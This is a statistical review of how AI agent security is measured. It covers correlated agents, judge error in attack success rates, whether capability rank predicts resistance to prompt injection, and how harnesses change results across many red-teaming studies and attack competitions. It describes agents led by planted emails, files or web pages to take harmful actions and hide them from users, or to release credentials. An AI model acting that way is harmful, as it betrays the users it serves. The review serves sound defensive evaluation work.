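Two agents with the same backbone model may make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If a sample has n members and the average correlation between any two of them is r, the sample carries as much information as

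n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent members. With r = 0 this is simply n, and with r = 1 it is one, however many members there are. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent agents. The result can never exceed 1/r, so at this correlation even a thousand agents would be worth fewer than two.

| Average correlation (r) | 4 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | Upper limit |
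|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, applied the formula to language models. Five small models judged whether each of about 63,500 Linux software packages was relevant to cryptography. Their votes had a correlation of about 0.52, which made the five equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. Some of this correlation comes from packages that are easy to classify rather than from shared mistakes. Five perfect models, for example, would agree on every package and have a correlation of 1.

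The 2024 top ten shows a similar pattern. Chen and Jiang report how many issues each pair of agents both resolved, and these overlaps can be used to calculate how closely Gru's results correlate with those of other agents across the 500 issues. The correlation is 0.52 for HoneyComb, 0.50 for SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.49 for AppMap Navie. Different developers built these agents, so much of the correlation probably comes from issues that are easy or hard for every agent.

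If vulnerabilities were as strongly correlated as task success, the 1,663 patches on 330 issues would provide only as much information as roughly 550 independent patches. The upper bound on Chen and Jiang's vulnerability rate would then be about 0.5%, instead of the 0.18% calculated by assuming full independence. Nobody has measured the correlation for vulnerabilities, so this is only an illustration.

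Shared issues limit what a study can show about other issues. The main concern in generalising to other agents is shared parts, which are common in the 2024 list. Amazon Q Developer and SWE-agent each appear twice, and four entries list GPT-4o as their backbone model: AutoCodeRover, AppMap Navie, EPAM's agent and one of the SWE-agent entries. That SWE-agent entry also shares its harness with the other, which ranks sixth. The remaining industry entries' backbone models can't be identified from their names, so there may be more overlap. If Amazon's prompts encouraged an insecure habit, that one product's flaw could appear in two of the ten entries and be mistaken for a problem with 20% of agents.

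Evidence on how much shared origins matter is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It reports substantially higher agreement between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between models that are individually more accurate. The last finding is a problem for top-ten lists, because choosing the best agents may also mean choosing the most similar ones.

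*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that when small models made rough numerical estimates, their errors correlated strongly (0.40 to 0.69 after adjusting for the size of the quantity), but models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. If this also holds for agents, picking them from ten different developers would do less to ensure independent errors than one might hope.

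Neither paper measured security failures or tested agents with tools, and two agents that share a model can still differ because of their harnesses, as the gap between OpenHands and AutoCodeRover suggests. So 0.5 is a reasonable guess for planning a study, but the true figure for agent security could be well above or below it.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

Attack success rates are also hard to compare because they can estimate different things. Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. They developed these conditions for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests it should refuse.

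The first condition, conceptual coherence, requires that comparing the two estimands would make sense even if both were known exactly. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The first score in effect counted a success if any of 392 tries worked, while the second allowed only one try. With 392 independent tries, a request that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 98% of cases, so the higher score doesn't show that the first method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one.

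Measurement validity, the other condition, asks whether each rate accurately measures its own estimand. One threat is the choice of attacks. A set of supposedly harmful requests that they examined included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any sensible policy. Another threat is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

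(share of real successes that the judge detects) × α + (share of failures that it wrongly counts) × (1 − α).

Suppose that attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time, and a judge decides whether each attack succeeded. For system A, the judge detects 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes. For system B, the figures are 90% and 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, yet A's measured success rate is 46% and B's is 60%. B looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge separately for each system.

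Vulnerability scanners with missing rules cause the same problem, because they flatter agents whose mistakes are mostly of the undetected kind.

In their notation, a system's response depends on the prompt and on φ, a set of configuration parameters such as the system prompt, the temperature and the maximum length of the output. They vary φ while keeping the system fixed. For agents, it makes sense to extend φ to everything a tester chooses: the backbone model and its version, the harness, the tools, the permissions and the reasoning effort. Each combination then has its own attack success rate, α(φ). A statement about "AI agents" is about a weighted average of these,

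α = Σ w(φ) α(φ),

where the weights w(φ) add up to 1 and describe the target population. For agents in use, w(φ) is the share of real work done with that combination. A top-ten study gives a weight of one tenth to each of ten combinations and zero to all others.

The choice of agents is part of the estimand. Two studies can use identical attacks, count attempts the same way and judge every outcome correctly, but their rates for "AI agents" will still differ if one averages over leaderboard entries and the other over products that companies have deployed. The choice also affects claims that agents have become safer since last year. If the new top ten has a lower attack success rate than the old one, the agents may have improved, or the leaderboard may have stopped accepting the products that were easiest to attack.

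## Whether a high rank predicts security

The argument that lower-ranked agents must be at least as vulnerable as the best ones only works if capable agents are more secure on average. This can be checked using several studies that attacked a range of models and compared the results with a measure of capability. A negative correlation between capability and attack success would support the argument, while a positive one would mean that top-ranked agents are easier targets.

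None of these studies used an agent's rank on a leaderboard such as SWE-bench Verified. They mostly ran different backbone models in similar harnesses and used a separate test of the model to measure capability. Their results therefore provide some evidence on whether a better model makes an agent safer, but none on the effect of a better harness.

### Two public attack competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest that the company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their own rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's records. Participants could argue with the agent directly or plant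 instructions in data it would read, and they did not know which model they were attacking. Automated judges scored the submissions, and human experts handled appeals.

The attackers succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model broke its rules in every scenario. Planted instructions worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the attacks and ran them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. They compared each model's average attack success rate with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to have somewhat lower rates, but some models did not fit the pattern. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but had substantially different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability benchmarks, but it was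 not proportionally more secure.

Gray Swan's later contest focused on planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes. The attacker controlled part of one email, file, web page or other item that the agent would read. The attacker could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action the agent had to take for the attack to succeed. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker's message has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

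In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply revealed any sign of it. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose which models to attack and how hard to try, so the rates partly reflect where skilled attackers spent their time. However, most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate.

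Across 13 models, the correlation between attack success and GPQA Diamond scores was r = −0.31 (p = 0.3). A linear fit on those scores would account for about 10% of the variation in attack success. If capability and attack success were unrelated, a sample of 13 models would still show a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time.

The correlation of −0.31 is weak evidence in either direction. Its standard 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which includes a strong protective effect, no effect and a mildly harmful one. With only 13 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 to pass the usual test of significance, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship of moderate size.

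The capability scores may also come from different configurations than the ones participants attacked. Dziemian and colleagues took most of the scores from Epoch AI but ran ten of the 13 models with reasoning switched off. If Epoch AI tested some of those ten with reasoning on, its scores overstate how capable those models were in the contest.

There is a clearer pattern among models from the same developer. Attacks succeeded less often on Claude Opus 4.5 than on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%), and less often on Sonnet than on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and more secure than Nova 1 Premier. This pattern is only suggestive, because three models would fall into the Claude order by chance one time in six. It largely disappears across developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time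 on Gemini and 4.8% of the time on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability, which fits their data better than any rule based on rank.

### Stronger models that were easier to attack

Other studies found the opposite relationship. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to train models to ignore injected instructions, and it also compares three Llama models without that training. From weakest to strongest at following instructions, they are Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. Prepared prompt injections succeeded most often on the strongest model in every benchmark in the comparison.

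With only three models, any one of them would have the highest rate on a given benchmark one time in three by chance, and extra benchmarks add little evidence if a model that is vulnerable on one tends to be vulnerable on the others. But two Qwen models in the same paper show a similar contrast on AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using assistants. Without defensive training, Qwen3-4B completed 43.3% of users' tasks and carried out 3.4% of attackers' instructions. The much stronger Qwen3.6-27B completed 89.7% of the tasks and carried out 26.7% of the attackers' instructions.

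Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, studied a different threat, a hostile agent inside a team of agents. This agent did its normal job, such as planning a trip, while trying to persuade the other agents to take one of 238 harmful actions. Among eight models, the attack success rate rose from 67.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 81.7% for a 70-billion-parameter one, and from 62.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 75.5% for GPT-4.1. Models that produced higher-quality output were also more vulnerable.

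In this comparison, the hostile agent used the same backbone model as its victims, so a stronger model also meant a stronger attacker. Nöther and colleagues avoided this problem in two further tests by using fixed attack text. When they added a malicious command to the user's request, it succeeded 52.0% of the time on the smaller Llama and 64.1% on the larger one. When they put a similar command in a tool's output, the rates were 27.5% and 30.9%. The larger model therefore did worse even against identical attacks, but the difference was small for the tool-output attack, which most resembles an ordinary indirect prompt injection.

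Qwen3, a reasoning model, also went against the trend. It had the lowest overall rate in the hostile-agent test, at 40.1%, compared with 70.8% for Qwen2.5. But its rate in the travel-planning scenarios, 94.6%, was the highest of all eight models.

*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in one harness on 87 long tasks, using six styles of prompt injection. Automatic checks on the simulated system's final state measured how much of the user's task and of the attacker's task the agent had completed. The table averages the results over the six styles.

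| Model | User's task completed under attack | Attacker's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38% | 27% |

Mou and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more susceptible, citing DeepSeek-V3.2 as the most susceptible and Qwen3-4B as the least. They also observe that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were generally less susceptible than their predecessors. Both observations can be true, but they support opposite guesses about how susceptible a new model will be.

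The correlation between the two columns is about 0.55, so models that completed more of the user's work also tended to complete more of the attacker's. Most of this apparent relationship depends on one weak model, Qwen3-4B, without which the correlation falls to about 0.13. The first column is an imperfect measure of capability, because an agent that obeys the attacker may abandon the user's task. GPT-4.1 completed 78.6% of the users' work with no attack but only 41.3% under one style of injection.

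### How inability can look like security

An agent needs skill to carry out an injected instruction, just as it does for an ordinary task. The attack success rate is roughly the product of two probabilities:

chance that the agent tries to comply × chance that it succeeds if it tries.

Suppose a weak agent tries to comply with 60% of attacks and carries out 40% of those, for an attack success rate of 24%. A strong agent tries to comply with only 30% but carries out 90% of those, for a rate of 27%. The strong agent tries to comply with half as many attacks but still looks slightly less secure. Greater skill makes an agent more likely to carry out the attacks it tries to comply with, and it may or may not make the agent less likely to try.

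Chen and colleagues show that a low attack success rate can be misleading. An earlier defence, SecAlign, reduced the attack success rate of Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo from 14.7% to zero, but it also reduced the share of users' tasks the model completed when there was no attack from 59.8% to 6.2%. Training had taught the model to ignore the last instruction it received, which was sometimes the user's request, and it could respond with nothing.

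Checking whether an agent completes the user's task as well as the attacker's in the same attacked run helps to separate resistance from inability. If it completes only the user's task, that is good evidence that it was able to act and did not follow the attack. If it completes neither, it may have resisted the attack or simply got stuck.

Many papers publish only two totals, the rate of task success under attack (U) and the attack success rate (A). These still limit the share of runs in which the agent did the user's task and the attack failed to between U − A (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of U and 1 − A. The share equals U − A when every successful attack happens in a run where the agent also finishes the user's task. The last column below applies this to the AgentDojo results that Chen and colleagues report.

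| Model | User's task, no attack | User's task, under attack | Attack success | User's task done and attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, undefended | 59.8% | 43.4% | 14.7% | 28.7–43.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 6.2% | 7.9% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 79.5% | 1.9% | 77.6–79.5% |
| GPT-4o | 79.4% | 67.4% | 20.4% | 47.0–67.4% |
| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 79.7% | 0.2% | 79.5–79.7% |
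| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9% | 52.6% | 27.9% | 24.7–52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% | 90.6% | 2.3% | 88.3–90.6% |

The SecAlign model has the lowest attack success rate and the worst result in the last column. The GPT and Gemini figures come from complete commercial systems, which may have defences outside the model, so they are not a clean comparison of backbone models.

The last column also has a weakness, because it rewards skill. An agent that ignores an injection but then fails the user's task for an ordinary reason gets no credit for resisting, so this figure shouldn't replace the attack success rate. A tester could also have the user, instead of the attacker, request the harmful action in a safe simulation. If the agent can't perform the action even then, its failure to perform it for the attacker doesn't show whether it would resist.

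### Differences in training

Some highly capable models resist attacks very well even though they are able to carry out the attacker's instructions. Developers train models to distrust instructions that arrive in data, and a capability ranking gives little indication of how much of this training a model has had. Meta-SecAlign training reduced the attack success rate against Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo from 14.7% to 1.9%, while the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, from 67.7% to 67.6%.

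The same training cut the attack success rate from 3.4% to 0.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 26.7% to 2.2% for Qwen3.6-27B, narrowing the gap between them from 23 percentage points to 1.5. Stronger models may therefore be easier targets mainly when they have had little defensive training.

Differences in security work could also explain why the results for models from one developer look different from those across developers. Anthropic may train all its models against prompt injection and gain more from that training in its stronger models, whereas another company may build an equally capable model and do less security work. A company with a large budget might also afford both a high rank and good defences. Rank would then predict security among large companies, but would stop doing so if a developer that had worked only on benchmark scores reached the top.

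A benchmark may not reveal the limits of defensive training. Chen and colleagues also tried an attack that uses the model's internal calculations to search for effective text. It succeeded on 47.1% of the test cases for the Meta-SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 70B, down from 98.1% without the defence. That is still far above the single-digit success rates of prepared attacks against the same model.

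### Disturbances without an attacker

Agents also have to cope with bad information that nobody planted. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has professional work such as investment banking, and Toolathlon has long tasks that use ordinary software. They made 12 altered versions of each task by removing information, adding irrelevant information or introducing errors. The alterations affected the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions.

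Robustness was measured by the share of its original score that a model lost, and capability by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. More capable models tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak. In the published figures, the rank correlation between capability and robustness is about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon. The correlations are positive because a higher number means more robustness, rather than more successful attacks. Neither was statistically significant.

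Models with almost the same capability score could also behave very differently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on the index, but on APEX-Agents one lost 4.4% of its score and the other 46.6%.

The robustness rankings on the two benchmarks had a correlation of only about 0.05. For example, Kimi-K3 lost the least on APEX-Agents but was in the middle on Toolathlon. If the true correlation is that low, there is hardly any general robustness for a leaderboard position to predict. With only ten models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.65.

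Resistance to accidental errors differs from resistance to an attacker, who can keep changing the text until something works, but both can depend on detecting suspicious input. Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the original. In 27 of them, the model's output contained no remark that anything might be wrong, and none of the 30 contained any suspicion that someone had altered the input.

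### What happens when a study includes only the top

Testing only top-ranked agents makes any relationship between capability and security harder to see, a problem statisticians call range restriction. In professional basketball, for example, height may be a poor predictor of who scores most because nearly all the players are tall.

Suppose that the correlation across all agents is −0.31, and that the agents in a top group have 40% of the full spread in capability, measured by the standard deviation. In the full population, capability accounts for 0.31² = 0.096 of the variance in attack success, and other causes account for the remaining 0.904. With 40% of the spread, the part due to capability shrinks to 0.096 × 0.4² = 0.015, while the rest stays the same. The new correlation is

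−√(0.015 / (0.015 + 0.904)) ≈ −0.13.

This assumes that attack success changes linearly with capability across the whole range, that agents are spread equally widely around that line at every level, and that the researcher selected them on capability alone. The correlation of −0.31 is also an estimate from only 13 models. Most of those models were already near the frontier, so the correlation among all agents in use could be stronger.

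A study needs about 80 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.31 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 460 to have the same chance of detecting one of −0.13. A study of ten leading agents that finds no link between rank and security therefore provides almost no evidence about whether one exists across the whole range.

Removing Qwen3-4B from the *ToolHazard* results cuts the spread in task completion to about 55% of its original size. The formula predicts that the correlation will then fall from 0.55 to about 0.34, but it falls to 0.13. Either the formula's assumption of a linear relationship is wrong here, or seven models are too few for the calculation to mean much.

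Selecting the top also leads to regression towards the mean. Agents with extreme scores on one measure will, on average, be less extreme on any other measure that is imperfectly correlated with it. Imagine a population of agents with an average attack success rate of 4% and a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A researcher picks a group whose capability is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of −0.31, the group's expected attack success rate is

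4 − 0.31 × 1.5 × 2.5 ≈ 2.8%.

The selected agents are exceptional at their tasks but only modestly better than average at resisting attacks. Individual agents at that level of capability would still vary in security almost as much as the whole population, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. The second competition's interval for the correlation runs from −0.74 to 0.29. The group would average about 1.2% if the true correlation were −0.74, and about 5.1%, which is worse than the population average, if it were 0.29. A researcher who reports the top group's rate as the rate for all agents could therefore overstate or understate it, and present evidence doesn't settle which is more likely.

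Regression to the mean also affects the capability scores. An agent near the top of a leaderboard has probably had some luck with the tasks, especially if its developers submitted only their best run. If 80% of the variance in scores reflects real differences between agents, an agent that scores 10 points above average has an expected score about 8 points above average on a comparable new set of tasks.

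The same caution applies to drops in performance under stress. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score on APEX-Agents, 88.0, and fell to 47.0 on the altered tasks. Its score would probably have dropped somewhat even on a fresh set of unaltered tasks, because a score based on 25 tasks is noisy and the highest of ten such scores is likely to be partly luck. But luck would rarely explain much more than 15 of those 41 points, so the alterations probably caused most of the drop.

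### Which attacks rank helps to predict

Rank is most useful for predicting resistance to prompt injections when the attacks have been public for some time and the comparison is between older and newer models from a developer that works on defences. On AgentDojo, attack success rates were 0.2% for GPT-5 and 2.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 20.4% for GPT-4o and 27.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *ToolHazard*, an attack style familiar from earlier benchmarks succeeded less than 5% of the time on each of the five larger models, but 11.8% of the time on Qwen3-8B. A recent, highly ranked model will probably resist such attacks better than a much older one, though its recency and its developer's training may explain this better than its rank.

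Less familiar attacks can reverse the order. One *ToolHazard* attack style, which Mou and colleagues call "reasoning criteria", succeeded more often on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.1 (45% against 30%) and more often on Gemini 3.1 Pro than on Gemini 2.5 Pro (63% against 33%). On the other five styles, the newer models did as well as or better than their predecessors. On SEP, a benchmark that hides extra instructions in text for a model to process, GPT-5 followed the hidden instruction in 52.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 37.4%. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of six injection techniques worked.

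Whether rank predicts security against persistent attackers depends on what the tester measures. In the first competition, attackers eventually broke every model in every scenario, so no ranking could predict which models would resist them. In the second, attackers found at least one successful attack in all 37 main scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 13 for Claude Opus 4.5. That difference is important, but it is more closely related to the developer than to GPQA scores.

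In one study of hostile agents inside a team, the larger models in two families did worse, but the attacker usually became stronger along with the victim. None of these studies measured how often agents write vulnerable code by accident, so their correlations shouldn't be applied to accidental flaws. Nöther and colleagues tested whether a hostile agent could get vulnerabilities into generated code, but those flaws were the attacker's goal.

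The choice of test can affect the results more than the choice of model. GPT-5 carried out 0.2% of the attacks on AgentDojo and an average of 39% of the attackers' work in *ToolHazard*. The two tests used different attacks, tasks, harnesses and scoring rules. The gap between the two figures is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in either set of results, so GPT-5's rank would have been little help in predicting both.

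## How the harness changes the result

The harness was only one of several differences behind GPT-5's contrasting results on AgentDojo and *ToolHazard*. To isolate its effect, a researcher has to run the same attacks on the same model in several harnesses. Leaderboards seldom allow this comparison, because they include only a few of the possible combinations of model and harness. If a top-ranked agent is easy to attack, the weakness could come from its model, its harness or the way the two work together.

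The source of a weakness determines which other agents the finding applies to. A weakness in the model should show up in other products that use that model, and a weakness in the harness should remain when the user switches models. A weakness that depends on the combination of model and harness may not appear in any other agent.

### Main effects and interactions

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of six models and three harnesses. Each of its 128 cases gives the agent an ordinary task and hides an attacker's instruction in something the agent handles during the task, such as a setup guide, a plug-in description or a web page. The agent works in a sandbox with simulated services. Each combination ran every case three times, and GPT-5.4 judged from the records whether the agent had finished the user's task and whether the attack had succeeded.

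The table shows the attack success rates for two of the models in two of the harnesses.

| | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 33.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Average | 43.0% | 19.7% | |

Switching the harness from OpenClaw to Nanobot lowers the attack success rate by about 23 points on average. The average effect of changing one factor is called its main effect. The main effect of the model is much smaller, with GLM-5.2 about 5 points worse than MiniMax M3.

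Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Nanobot lowers the rate by 42.1 points for GLM-5.2 but by only 4.4 points for MiniMax M3, so the interaction is 37.7 points. Without it, GLM-5.2's rate on Nanobot would also have improved by 4.4 points, to 50.3% instead of 12.6%.

Changing the harness can reverse which model is safer. MiniMax M3 is safer than GLM-5.2 by 23.5 points on OpenClaw but less safe by 14.2 points on Nanobot. The average difference between the models is 5 points, much smaller than the gap on either harness.

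Interactions between model and harness don't always reverse a ranking. Kimi K2.6 improved from 80.9% to 55.2% on Nanobot, far more than MiniMax M3 did, but it was still the less secure of the two.

### Four models in three harnesses

Bai and colleagues ran four of their models in all three harnesses, with these attack success rates:

| | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
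| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2's rate was more than four times as high on OpenClaw as on Nanobot. MiniMax M3 was the safest model on OpenClaw and Hermes, but GLM-5.2 was the safest on Nanobot. Hermes was the safest harness for MiniMax M3, and Nanobot was the safest for the other three models.

The choice of model still mattered most. Differences between the models' averages account for about 66% of the variation among these 12 rates, differences between the harnesses' averages for 19%, and the interaction between model and harness for the remaining 15%. The rates varied little between repeated runs, so chance explains only a small part of that 15%. These percentages apply to the models and harnesses in the table, and the harness could account for a larger share if the harnesses were more varied.

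GLM-5.2 completed 92.9% of users' tasks on Nanobot and 95.3% on OpenClaw, so inability doesn't explain its low attack success rate on Nanobot. It identified a specific security risk in 92.2% of its OpenClaw runs, and attacks succeeded in 54.7%, so at least 46.9% of runs had both. Failure to notice the attacks therefore doesn't explain its high rate on OpenClaw, though in some of these runs the warning may have come too late.

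In one case, GLM-5.2 released newly replaced credentials on OpenClaw but refused the corresponding request on Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that the harnesses give the model different information about where text came from and what the user has authorised, but they acknowledge that individual runs can't establish this as the cause. Errors by the judge, GPT-5.4, are unlikely to explain a gap of 42 points, though they could matter more for small gaps. Its verdicts on attack success matched rule-based checks in 89.7% of 360 sampled runs.

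Two better-known models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, ran only on OpenClaw, where their rates were 75.6% and 47.7%. This 28-point gap is weak evidence that Opus 4.7 is the safer model, because a gap almost as large, between GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3, reversed on Nanobot.

### Other comparisons between harnesses

A harness can also be safer against one kind of attack and less safe against another. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three harnesses on 120 scenarios from jobs such as finance and healthcare. The attacker could put text in a skill file (working instructions that the agent reads), an email or a web page. The third harness, NemoClaw, runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox that restricts file and network access.

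| Harness | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |

Skill files were the most dangerous attack route on OpenClaw, while email was the most dangerous on Nanobot. A tester who used only skill files would conclude that Nanobot was slightly safer than OpenClaw, and one who used only emails would conclude that it was much less safe.

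These differences are less certain than the ones in *HarnessRisk*. If results from the two harnesses were independent, a gap of 8.6 points on 120 scenarios would arise by chance nearly one time in five. Both harnesses ran the same scenarios, so comparing results scenario by scenario might be more precise.

Wei and colleagues describe 40 scenarios per route, each scored by the majority result of three trials. But Nanobot's 33.3% for web pages can't come from 40 majority results, because a third of 40 isn't a whole number. The Nanobot and NemoClaw figures would fit if they were based on individual trials or on only 24 scenarios per route, so they may not be directly comparable with OpenClaw's.

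Wei and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the model and harness together. Their data can't show this directly, because they changed the harness for only one model. If every other model had also been 8.6 points worse on Nanobot, the harness would have a main effect but no interaction with the model.

Puppala, Hossain and colleagues also held the model fixed in *Agent-Fence*, but they used eight harnesses. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct research tasks and applied up to 14 classes of attack over several turns. They counted a run as a security break if, for example, the agent used a tool without permission, obeyed someone who lacked authority or let an attacker change its goal. The average break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT.

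This is good evidence that harnesses can differ widely when they run the same model, but it isn't a reliable ranking of products. Puppala and colleagues averaged over the attack classes that applied to each harness, which weren't the same for all eight. They also kept differences in tools and retry rules that were part of a harness's design, and they say they don't claim to rank implementations. When they repeated some experiments with a second model, the absolute rates changed but the relative differences between harnesses remained. That looks more like a main effect of the harness than the reversal in *HarnessRisk* does.

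In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared coding agents, including commercial products. They tested Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae with several backbone models each. They adapted the attack to each agent and made up to ten attempts per combination of agent and model to get it to run an attacker's command.

In the older versions, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded every time in both Cursor and Cline. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 90% of the time in Cursor but only 20% of the time in Cline. Xie and colleagues found that Cline's built-in instructions restricted which commands the agent could run, while Cursor's had no comparable rule. A written rule in a harness protects the user only if the model obeys it, so one explanation for the results is that GPT-5 usually followed Cline's rule and Sonnet 4 didn't.

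A later revision of the study added newer versions of the agents. With Sonnet 4, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 10% in Cursor but only to 90% in Cline. Ten attempts are too few to interpret the change in Cline, but the drop in Cursor is too large to be chance. Xie and colleagues attribute it to a redesign in which Cursor shows the model only the names of external tools instead of their full descriptions, which can contain an attacker's text. Cursor's developer also manages access to the model, so other changes may have contributed. Either way, a result for "Cursor with Sonnet 4" can become outdated even if the named model stays the same.

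### A small average effect with large differences underneath

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the best evidence that harnesses matter little. It reports 60,112 scored evaluations of six models. Each model answered questions directly and through three harnesses. One alternated reasoning with actions, another used several agents, and the third, called map-reduce, split a task into parts and merged the answers. The choice of harness explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

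The evaluations measured bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and over-refusal (rejecting harmless requests). None involved an attacker. An agent that avoids biased answers in every harness could still follow instructions in a malicious email in one of them, so the 0.5% figure can't be applied to prompt injection.

Share of variance can also make an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose attacks succeed 45% of the time in one harness and 55% in another, with the same number of runs in each. That 10-point difference explains only 1% of the variance in individual outcomes, because outcomes vary much more within each harness than between the two. In *HarnessRisk*, the harness accounts for 19% of the variation among the 12 average rates but only about 3% of the variance among individual runs. The 3% is still several times Gringras's figure, but it is much closer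 to it than the 19% is.

Averaging also hides effects that go in opposite directions. Compared with direct questioning, the map-reduce harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points on the same sycophancy questions. The changes differ by 35.6 points, but their average is a gain of only one point.

Across all models and benchmarks, map-reduce lowered scores by 7.3 points, while the other two harnesses each lowered them by 0.8 points. Map-reduce lowered scores partly because it changed the test. When it split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so the model answered an open-ended question instead. In a separate comparison, Gringras found that switching between these formats could change scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. Security tests can have a similar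 problem. If a harness shortens a long document before the model sees it and happens to cut out the attacker's text, the attack fails even though the model never had to resist it.

Gringras also calculated a generalisability coefficient for a single safety score that combines the four benchmarks. The coefficient estimates how much of the difference between models' average scores would persist under other comparable test conditions. It ranges from 0, meaning the differences depend entirely on the test conditions used, to 1, meaning they are completely stable.

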